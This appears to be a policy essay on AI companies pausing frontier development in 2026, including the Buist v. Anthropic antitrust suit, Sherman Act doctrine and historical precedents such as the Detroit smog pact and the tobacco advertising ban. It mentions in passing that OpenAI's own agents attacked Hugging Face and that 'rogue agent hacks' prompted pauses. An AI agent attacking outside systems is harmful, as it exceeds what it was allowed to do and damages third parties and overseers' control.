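Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its initial public offering, which raised $81 billion and was the largest on record. Its shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any sign of restraint, because the delay was short and investors had other news to consider, including rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Nobody knows how shareholders would react to a year-long halt.

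Customers may be harder to keep than shareholders. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable model. A company can do both by pausing briefly after a public accident.

Some people suspect that the companies gave up very little by pausing. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions cynical explanations for the summer slowdown, including a wish to shut out competitors, a need to control spending before going public, and a shortage of compute. After the November announcement, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on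 later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could settle this if they saw both the original schedule and how the chips were being used.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei said the company had already reassigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are harder to dismiss, because people working on security cannot also be preparing the next training run.

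Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public-benefit corporations, which gives them some legal room to pause alone. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. A board could therefore defend a pause that cost shareholders money, but it could just as easily defend continuing by arguing that a careful company should stay at the frontier. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue to enforce this duty. Public-benefit status hardly matters for a six-week delay, because directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion over when to launch a product. It would matter more in a long pause that destroyed much of the company's value.

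### Does a lone pause only change who leads?

The pauses of 2026 were too short to properly test Anthropic's prediction that a pause by one company would change little except which company leads. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working during a six-week pause would increase its AI's task length by about 27 percent. A pausing company with a narrow lead could lose it, but one three months ahead would keep just over half its lead.

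Competitors kept developing AI during Anthropic's November delay. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol that month. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The prediction is weaker for accidents. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could reduce the chance of another attack by stopping them, even if every other company kept training. A lone pause can also make the paused model safer whether or not rivals slow down, as the work on Astra suggests.

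RogerDearnaley's defence of Anthropic's strategy helps show when a pause is worth falling behind rivals. Suppose things go well with 80 percent probability if Anthropic reaches the most powerful systems first, and with 60 percent if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall probability is 70 percent. If it stops for good, the probability falls to 60 percent. But a short pause might lower Anthropic's chance of being first to 40 percent while raising the probability that things go well if it is first to 85 percent. The overall probability would still be 70 percent, so any greater gain in safety would make the pause worthwhile, even if rivals did not respond.

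The result depends on Anthropic being the more careful company. Every company can believe it is the more careful one, and if they all do, each has a reason to keep its pauses short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing at all the frontier companies, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

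## Buist v. Anthropic and the antitrust law on agreeing to slow down

Agreeing with rivals on a common pace carries a legal risk that pausing independently does not. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI (named in the suit as SpaceXAI), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. They sued six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed with him. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is before the federal court for the Northern District of California.

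### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent other paid subscribers nationwide, which requires a judge to approve the class. They claim that subscribers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They want an injunction against the agreement, a jury trial and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

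Price-fixing cases often depend on secret meetings or leaked emails. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other companies' replies were the acceptance. The confirmation was presumably OpenAI's statement that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July staff statement.

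The plaintiffs also cite the companies' legal caution as evidence against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say no waiver exists. They treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. A jury might find this persuasive, but a company can question whether a plan is legal without agreeing to it. If courts accepted the argument, companies would have a reason to stop raising such questions.

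The dispute is about who may decide to slow AI development. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

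These are all allegations, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any of them by early December 2026. That would be normal for a case of this age. Defendants who waive formal delivery of the complaint have 60 days to respond. In a large antitrust case they nearly always start by asking the judge to dismiss it, and judges often take months to decide.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Without an agreement, the claim fails even if customers were harmed.

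The agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which a plaintiff can prove through circumstantial evidence. The most useful precedent for the *Buist* plaintiffs is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a group of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded that they set minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. The Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another, because each knew that the others had received the same invitation and each went along with it.

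Amodei's essay could be the equivalent of that letter. But the film distributors changed their terms after the letter, and the *Buist* plaintiffs have to show that the AI companies did more than welcome a proposal.

Competitors can also behave alike without agreeing to. In a market with few sellers, each can watch the others, recognise that they all gain from high prices and keep its own prices high. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court called this tacit collusion and said it was "not in itself unlawful". By the same logic, neither company would violate Section 1 if OpenAI noticed that Anthropic had delayed a training run, concluded that it could delay too without falling too far behind, and slowed down.

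This is a lawful route to a joint slowdown, but it works only if the companies can see each other's restraint in time to respond, which they could not do during the summer.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint alleging a conspiracy must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. Parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the large regional phone companies for staying out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might bring in quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court still ruled that the complaint should be dismissed, because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory.

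The *Buist* plaintiffs have more evidence of communication than that. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, a commentary written by ChatGPT-5.6 and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists closely timed statements, alleged meetings between competitors and an alleged working group dating from July. It describes the plaintiffs' chances of reaching discovery, when companies must hand over internal documents, as respectable. That seems fair for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since OpenAI has confirmed that the three were talking. The case against xAI is weaker because little besides Musk's public agreement connects it to the others.

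The plaintiffs' case lacks parallel conduct. The phone companies in *Twombly* had stayed out of one another's territories, but the AI companies mostly kept racing. OpenAI released two new models in the same month Anthropic announced a delay.

A case about airline baggage fees shows what can happen when rivals speak in public and then act alike. In October 2008, the chief executive of AirTran told investors that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but was waiting for its largest competitor in Atlanta, Delta. Delta announced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. Passengers sued, and the judge let the case proceed based on such statements. After years of discovery, the airlines won without a trial because the evidence was also consistent with each having decided independently. Anthropic's June essay, where it said it expected to slow down if others verifiably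 did the same, resembles the AirTran remark. If other companies had slowed down soon afterwards, they might have faced the same long lawsuit, even if they eventually won.

An offer that nobody accepts does not violate Section 1, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against it under its own statute. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest terms for ending a price war. Private plaintiffs cannot bring this kind of claim.

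### When a court hears no justification

Once plaintiffs have proved an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on which legal standard the court applies. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement among competitors as per se illegal, meaning they condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. Price-fixing is the best-known kind. Agreements to limit output are another, because rivals who jointly produce less can charge more. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn both this way because they are so likely to harm competition.

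A coordinated pause looks like an output limit. Felstead describes it as an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If the pause were treated as a per se offence, a court would have to condemn it, and the companies could not defend themselves with evidence about biological weapons or escaped agents, however strong. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se offences as crimes, with maximum penalties of ten years in prison for an individual and, in most cases, a $100 million fine for a company.

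*NCAA* helps the plaintiffs less than that passage suggests. The NCAA, which governs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court recognised this as a limit on output but did not apply the per se rule, because college football cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. The Court considered the NCAA's justifications and struck down the limit anyway. The AI companies could not easily claim that their product depends on cooperation, since they have competed fiercely for years to sell it. They could argue instead that judges should save the per se rule for kinds of agreement they know well, and that no court has yet judged an agreement to slow AI research.

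The alternative is the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's effects on competition. It normally proceeds in three steps:

1. The plaintiffs show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The defendants show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiffs show that a less restrictive arrangement could achieve the same benefit.

If the plaintiffs fail at the last step, the court may still weigh the harm against the benefit, but few cases get that far. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a survey in which about 90 percent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 had ended because the plaintiff failed to show substantial harm. The *Buist* plaintiffs might have a better chance than most of showing such harm if they could prove a working agreement, because the four defendants make most of the leading American models and a shared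 limit on the speed of development would restrain what they compete on.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, defendants cannot win simply by showing that an agreement is good for society. The benefit has to be to competition. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. Without trying to find out whether that was true, the Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

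The AI companies' main public argument for slowing together is that competition prevents each of them from being careful enough, which is close to what the engineers said about bidding. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. He allows that they might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, since the dangers of AI are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. A court would therefore have to distinguish the two cases mainly by the scale of the harm, which would be difficult under the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

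The companies would have a stronger argument that a safety rule makes the market work better. Business customers may hesitate to buy AI agents because they cannot tell which ones are safe. A common test would let them compare products and might lead them to buy more. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about electrical conduit, the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if the process for setting them prevents members with a financial interest from biasing it.

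This argument works for a rule against releasing models before they pass certain tests, but it is less convincing for a limit on how fast companies improve their models, because slower progress does not by itself help customers choose. The plaintiffs could also argue that a less restrictive arrangement was available, citing the White House accord, under which the same companies accepted audits and internal controls without limiting their speed. The companies would then have to explain why the audits were not enough.

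### Arguments open to the companies

The companies can argue that there was nothing definite to agree to. Amodei proposed limiting the rate of progress but did not say what the limits should be, and his rivals replied with general support. Nobody has announced a maximum speed, a way to measure it or a start date. In Altman's reply, OpenAI also welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements, which would be a law rather than an agreement between companies. This is probably their strongest argument on the public record, but an illegal agreement can be quite vague, and the private talks may have been more specific than the posts. If the case reaches discovery, agendas, messages and release schedules will matter far more than what the executives wrote publicly.

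The timing of the lawsuit gives the defendants another argument. The plaintiffs filed it less than a week after the essay, too soon for subscribers to have received noticeably worse models. Federal law allows damages only for an injury that has already happened, but a threatened injury is enough for an injunction. The claim for an injunction is therefore stronger than the claim for damages.

Events since September have not helped the plaintiffs much either. In October, after the alleged agreement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's six-week training delay is the most likely source of a measurable loss, but the company presented the delay as its own decision, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may make such decisions alone.

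The companies could also argue that a slowdown does not limit output in the usual sense. They would sell as many subscriptions and answer as many questions as before, and might serve more customers, since doing less research would free up chips to run existing models. Only the improvement of those models would slow. But customers pay for quality as well as quantity, and an agreement among car makers to stop improving brakes would be objectionable even if they kept making as many cars. Competitors in older cases have also faced legal action for jointly holding back a technology. The argument could still help the companies avoid the per se rule, even if it does not win the case.

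The companies also have a constitutional right to petition the government together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even if that harm was their only purpose. The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort, so signing it is probably protected speech, which a court would be reluctant to treat as an offence.

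That protection covers asking for a slowdown but not carrying one out. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients at public expense refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that they could lobby together but not stop work together, although many people thought their cause was just. AI companies that jointly paused until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position.

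### The legal risk of Alaga and Schuett's four versions

Several of these defences depend on the companies having agreed on few details. They would be much weaker if the companies adopted a detailed plan such as Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme. Under that scheme, when one company's model fails a test, other companies also stop work on similar models while researchers investigate the danger and develop safeguards.

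Suppose a test shows that one company's new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Antitrust law does not prevent that company from deciding on its own to stop. The legal difficulty arises if a competitor whose own model has not failed any test also stops. Whether that competitor acted under an agreement depends on which of the four versions the industry has adopted.

| Version | Why the competitor stops | Antitrust risk |
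|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own judgement, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, possibly per se illegal |
| Shared auditor | A contract with the auditor | Medium |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | Very low |

Voluntary pausing is legally safe because no company has promised another anything, but only if each company really decides for itself. A public warning that a model has failed a test gives every developer new information about danger, and several might sensibly stop in response. If one company privately called another to ask what it planned to do, the same pause would be much more like the conduct in *Interstate Circuit*.

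Anthropic's June conditions most resemble a pausing agreement, which is also the version most vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. Felstead sees a serious risk that a court would treat it as a bare restriction on output. It would not help the companies much that the pause is temporary or that they would compete again afterward, because antitrust law also prohibits short-lived cartels.

The shared auditor is harder to assess. Each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor and makes no direct promise to its rivals, so its lawyers could argue that it has no agreement with them. Felstead considers this version more defensible but notes that one company's failed test would still suppress another company's output. Courts also have long experience with competitors who coordinate through a middleman. If each company signed because it knew the others were signing, a judge could find an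 agreement among all of them and treat the auditor as its organizer.

One way to lower the antitrust risk is to write the contract so that a company pauses only when its own model fails a safety test. Each company would then be buying a safety inspection, and its obligations would not depend on its rivals. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic let in during the autumn work more or less like this. But a rival with a similar, equally dangerous model could continue until its own test, so the pause would no longer be coordinated. Giving every company the same fairly strict test in the same month would restore some of the coordination. Agreeing on the test and its date would raise the antitrust question again, although the agreement would be closer to an ordinary safety standard.

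If a law required the companies to stop, Felstead writes, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The companies would still need to be careful about any agreement that went beyond the statute. Informal encouragement from officials would not be a substitute for a law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices and had gone along with it, and the Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity. An approving remark from the White House would probably make a federal prosecution of the AI companies less likely but give them no immunity.

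### A pause that works leaves evidence

Companies that want a pause to last need to commit to it, tell one another when it begins, check that everyone has stopped and respond to cheating. Felstead points out that these same features establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The *Buist* plaintiffs have to ask a court to infer an agreement from a series of essays and posts, whereas plaintiffs challenging a working pause could cite the contract itself. The companies' notices to one another would show that one company's test result had stopped another company's work. The inspection reports would show who had complied and for how long, which an economist could use to calculate damages.

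Keeping the agreement vague might reduce the companies' legal risk, but it would also remove what makes a pause stable in the two-firm game. In that game, a worried company needs to see that its rival has stopped, and a sceptical company needs to face a penalty for continuing. Without these conditions, the pause would have trouble surviving a rumour that one company was cheating.

Even a pause the companies never discussed might expose them to antitrust liability. Courts are quicker to infer an agreement when firms do something that would have been against their interests if they had acted alone. The July signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept any laboratory from slowing down alone, and the plaintiffs cite that passage. If all four companies slowed down in the same month, a lawyer could use the passage to argue that each must have had an assurance from the others.

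A company can protect itself against an antitrust claim by having its own reason to pause and a record of that reason. OpenAI had such a reason in the summer, when its agents had just attacked Hugging Face and it had to secure its test environments whatever anyone else did. A company that paused only because its rivals were pausing would find it harder to defend itself, since its internal emails would presumably reveal that motive.

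The same law makes a private pause difficult to enforce. Suppose each company deposits $1 billion, which it loses if it cheats. A cheater could refuse to forfeit the money by arguing that the agreement was illegal from the start. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a company to raise this defence when a union's benefit funds sued it for payments it had promised to make. If a judge agreed that the pause violated the Sherman Act, the other companies could not collect the penalty. They could then deter cheating only by threatening to resume racing, and that threat is weakest near the end of a pause.

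### What it would cost to lose

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 million people subscribe at $20 a month and an illegal slowdown lasts six months. They pay $1.2 billion in that time. If the slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less to them than it would otherwise have been, they lost $60 million. The court would triple this to $180 million, and the companies would also have to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

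Each company is liable for the full $180 million, although the subscribers can collect it only once. A company that pays more than its share cannot make the others reimburse it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). If three of the four settled early for $10 million each, the court would subtract their $30 million from the tripled sum. The last company would owe $150 million, although an equal share would have been $45 million. Defendants in antitrust cases therefore often hurry to settle, even when they think they might win.

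The 5 percent is the hardest number to prove. An economist would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the slowdown and how much more they would have been worth to subscribers. The companies could reply that faster development might also have brought more accidents, which would have made the service worth less. A judge who rejected safety as a justification for the agreement might still let a jury consider it when calculating the loss.

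Losing $180 million would not hurt companies of this size much. It is about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public. But damages grow with the length of a pause and with how much difference it makes, so the pauses most likely to reduce the danger would also risk the largest damages. With 50 million subscribers, a two-year pause and a 20 percent loss of value, the same calculation gives $4.8 billion, or $14.4 billion after tripling.

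In the two-firm game, each company gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race. If the risk of an antitrust suit lowers the expected payoff of each company that joins a pause by *g*, pausing together is worth only 3 − *g*. Once *g* exceeds 1, both companies would rather race, even if each trusts the other completely. A company that joins an illegal agreement and then breaks it can still be liable, so cheating does not remove the risk. Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from joining a pause, and better inspection would not change that.

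An injunction might matter more to the companies than the damages. A narrow one would only forbid them to agree on a rate of progress. If the judge wrote it broadly, cautious lawyers might also keep staff out of joint meetings about dangerous capabilities or security breaches, though most people on both sides of the case would presumably like those meetings to continue.

Antitrust law can affect companies even if they win in court. Felstead thinks the practical question for a lab's chief lawyer is whether to risk years of litigation, with more class actions following the first. A sympathetic Justice Department could decline to sue, but state attorneys general and subscribers could still do so.

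## Earlier agreements among rivals to hold back a product or technology

Rivals in other fields have agreed to hold back products or experiments. Some wanted to avoid the cost of making their products cleaner, and others feared what their work might release. Officials broke up two of these agreements, replaced a third with a law and left the rest alone.

### Detroit and the smog

By the mid-1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The four largest American carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors) responded by pooling their research through their trade association. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. They also agreed that none would release or announce a device unless the others consented, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Central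 District of California.

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four companies and the association under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 not to compete over pollution controls. Time's *Autos* pointed out that month that the government had itself encouraged carmakers to cooperate on them.

A carmaker could not cheat in secret, because its rivals could inspect any car it sold. The punishment for breaking the agreement was mild. The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* recounts that the other companies rebuked Ford in 1957 after it boasted to the press about an exhaust device it had tested. The patent agreement probably did more to discourage companies from acting alone. If Ford had invented a good device, its rivals could have used it too, so Ford would have gained little by being first. In the two-firm game, this lowers the reward for continuing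 alone from 4 towards the 3 that each firm gets when both hold back. S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control in Los Angeles County, complained in 1964 that the arrangement ensured "no manufacturer would break ranks".

Drivers also had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since most of the benefit went to other people, whereas AI customers will pay for a more capable model. The carmakers' alleged success in keeping their agreement for sixteen years is therefore weak evidence that AI companies could do the same.

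Competition eventually came from outside the car industry. California law required exhaust controls on new cars about a year after the state certified two devices. In June 1964 the state approved four, none made by a carmaker. The carmakers had been trying to delay the requirement until the 1967 models, but in August they agreed to meet it for 1966, mainly with engine adjustments that Chrysler had known about since 1957. The carmakers' earlier agreement with one another had covered the main sellers of cars but not parts makers, who could trigger the requirement by getting their own devices certified.

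According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), a grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. A 1968 Justice Department memo had recommended criminal charges, but the lawsuit ended in October 1969 when the court approved a consent decree, a settlement in which the companies promised to stop without admitting that they had broken the law.

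The department and the companies later agreed to let the decree lapse. In 1981 the judge withdrew his approval because they had skipped a required procedure, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A new version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), ran for another five years. It prohibited agreements to delay the installation of pollution controls and let the Justice Department inspect the companies' records and interview their staff. An AI pause would need similar inspection rights, though the government wanted these to make sure that the automakers were not waiting for one another.

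### German carmakers and the legal minimum

In the European case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group made a narrower agreement about AdBlue, a fluid that diesel cars can inject into their exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more of the fluid can clean the exhaust better, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The three carmakers settled on common tank sizes and common distances between refills, and exchanged estimates of how much fluid their cars would use. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates this conduct from June 25, 2009 to October 1, 2014.

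The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, concluded that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. It did not have to decide whether their cars met the legal minimum. Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding on car emission* (2021) and IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission* (2021) report that the Commission fined Volkswagen €502,362,000 and BMW €372,827,000 in July 2021. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

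The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before fined companies solely for limiting technical development, but AI companies could not count on the same reduction. The EU treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development", so a joint limit on the pace of AI research would fall close to its wording. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission treated the carmakers' agreement as harmful by its nature, and so did not need to show that they had carried it out. By that reasoning, AI companies could be liable in Europe for signing an agreement to slow down before any of them had done so.

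Each carmaker could check the others' tank sizes once the cars were on sale, and their engineers met regularly in what they called "circles of five". The main threat to the agreement was that a member would confess. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by confessing, and Volkswagen earned a 45 percent reduction for cooperating later. Under a similar policy, the US Justice Department does not criminally prosecute the first cartel member to come forward. A company in a secret AI pause could therefore betray its rivals by training in private or by reporting the agreement. A public pause would remove most of the benefit of confessing, since the authorities would already know about the agreement, but it would also give plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit.

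The Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter listing joint work that it saw no reason to challenge. The companies could standardise the neck of the AdBlue tank so that any pump or bottle would fit. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more. They could also prepare a common position on future emissions law, provided they did not use the discussions to coordinate what they sold.

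The same distinction between a minimum and a maximum applies to Amodei's second step, which combines common safety standards with limits on the rate of progress. A shared minimum standard for testing would resemble the permitted quality requirements, as long as any company could test more thoroughly. A limit on progress is a maximum and resembles the conduct the Commission punished. Even the safety standards could become a problem if the companies agreed that none would exceed them and make the others look careless.

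### Four carmakers that agreed to do more

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California's air regulator to meet stricter emissions targets than the Trump administration was planning for the country. This was nearly the reverse of the German case, since the companies were accepting more pollution control. The Justice Department still opened an antitrust investigation, which became public that September, according to JURIST's *DOJ investigating automakers over California emissions agreement* (2019).

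Justice Department officials wanted to know whether the four carmakers had agreed on the outlines of the deal among themselves before taking it to California (PYMNTS, *DOJ drops antitrust probe of auto makers in CA emissions deal*). A company may accept a regulator's terms, even if it knows that its rivals are accepting the same ones, but a prior understanding among the companies would be harder to defend. On February 7, 2020, the department told the carmakers that it had closed the case without action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*). It had not found a violation (Associated Press, *Feds End CA-Auto Antitrust Probe*).

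The Japan Times' *Trump administration closes antitrust probe carmakers emissions pact* (2020) quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, calling the outcome a defeat for the president's "weaponization of federal agencies". John Elias, a career official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, supported that view in June 2020, when he told a House committee that the division's leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the carmakers on Twitter.

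The case is a limited precedent because it produced no court ruling, but the deal's design is useful. No company had to police its rivals, because they all made their promises to a public body that could test their cars and penalise breaches. In August 2020 California turned the deal into a separate contract with each company. Testing was not foolproof, though, as Volkswagen had spent years selling diesel cars with software that recognised official tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

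The investigation also shows that a good cause does not protect companies from scrutiny by prosecutors when the president dislikes their agreement. AI companies that slowed down against the wishes of the White House could face months of inquiry even if they had done nothing illegal.

### Cigarettes leave television

Cigarette makers offered to give up broadcast advertising, which helped them sell a dangerous product. By 1969 they were under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. Since 1967 the FCC had required stations that carried cigarette commercials to also broadcast anti-smoking messages, and it was now proposing to ban the commercials.

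On July 22, 1969, Philip Morris chairman Joseph Cullman spoke for all nine American cigarette makers before a Senate subcommittee. Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio on December 31 if the broadcasters agreed, or by September 1970 at the latest, when their contracts ran out. The FCC and the Federal Trade Commission promised to drop their plans for strict regulation if the industry could make the offer work.

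The cigarette companies asked for protection from antitrust law in return. Time reported that cigarette commercials brought broadcasters about $225 million a year, and that the companies feared stations would accuse them of collusion and sue for treble damages. Their request resembles Amodei's for a narrow waiver, although the cigarette companies feared lawsuits from businesses they paid rather than from their own customers.

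Congress banned the advertising instead. President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act on April 1, 1970, and the commercials ended after January 1, 1971. Broadcasters challenged the ban in court and lost. Once the law required every cigarette maker to stop, the companies no longer needed an agreement with one another or an exemption to protect it.

Anyone with a television could have spotted a cigarette company that broke a promise to stop advertising there. Under the companies' private offer, it is hard to see who would have punished the cheating, since the other companies could only have started advertising again. The statute made the government responsible for enforcement, and stations that broadcast the ads would have risked their licences. It also covered new companies entering the market. But it applied only to cigarettes, and some manufacturers kept advertising little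 cigars on television until Congress closed the gap in 1973. Under a law to pause AI, companies would be similarly tempted to relabel their products, for instance by describing a large training run as several smaller ones.

The companies accepted the ban more easily because it suited them. Much of their advertising was aimed at taking smokers from one another, so they could all save money by stopping together. Most of the free anti-smoking messages also disappeared along with the commercials. According to Mother Jones, Cullman also liked the ban because new brands would be too expensive to launch without television. The magazine adds that industry lawyers got a clause into the law that overrode state law and later became a key defence against lawsuits. The ban is a fair precedent for critics who suspect the leading AI companies of wanting to shut out competitors, although it did remove the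 commercials.

Delay would be a bigger problem for AI. More than 17 months passed between Cullman's offer and the end of the commercials. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubled every four months, it would grow about nineteenfold in that time. Companies waiting for Congress to replace their agreement with a law would have to slow down alone, risk an antitrust suit or keep racing.

Tobacco companies asked for antitrust immunity again in the 1990s, while negotiating a national settlement that would restrict their marketing. The FTC called the request premature because court orders might make an exemption unnecessary. If Congress granted one, the agency wanted it "drafted very narrowly" and limited to carrying out the agreed restrictions.

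### Holding back a remedy or a danger

The carmakers in Detroit and Germany held back equipment that would have protected other people from their products. The cigarette makers offered to hold back commercials that encouraged a deadly habit, and AI companies say they want to hold back capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Most people would see a moral difference between holding back a protection and holding back something harmful, but it mostly makes little difference under American antitrust law.

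After the smog case, twenty-two states and several cities and counties asked the courts to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to old cars at their own expense. The trial judge refused in 1973, writing that the antitrust laws exist to preserve competition, "no more and no less". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld his decision in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The plaintiffs had admitted that the carmakers were by then competing fiercely over pollution controls and that the remaining harm was to the air. The court would not use antitrust law to repair that kind of harm.

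That ruling concerned remedies, not whether the carmakers had broken the law. But if dirtier air does not count against companies that restrain competition, it is hard to argue that greater safety should count in their favour. The engineers who defended their ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure lost for much the same reason.

Judges also have a practical reason to be wary, because companies that suppress a safety device rarely describe their conduct that way. Lloyd Cutler, the lawyer for the carmakers' association, told the court in 1969 that he knew of no earlier case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem. To reject his description of the agreement as technology sharing, a judge would have had to work out how well the devices of the 1950s performed and whether the companies could have installed them sooner. An AI case would require similar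 judgements about unreleased models, and the defendants would hold most of the evidence.

A single agreement can also delay both dangerous capabilities and safety improvements. OpenAI's Astra was more capable than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved better in the company's tests. A pause that began just before Astra would have kept a model with more dangerous hacking abilities off the market, but it would also have left a less trustworthy model in use.

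An agreement among rivals can be a mistake even when a regulator arranges it. The US Federal Trade Commission arranged several industry-wide agreements on cigarette advertising without going to court. Under one of them, in 1960, the companies stopped advertising their cigarettes' tar and nicotine content. The agency considered such claims misleading, but the agreement also removed much of the reason to compete over lower-tar cigarettes, and in 1966 the agency allowed the claims again.

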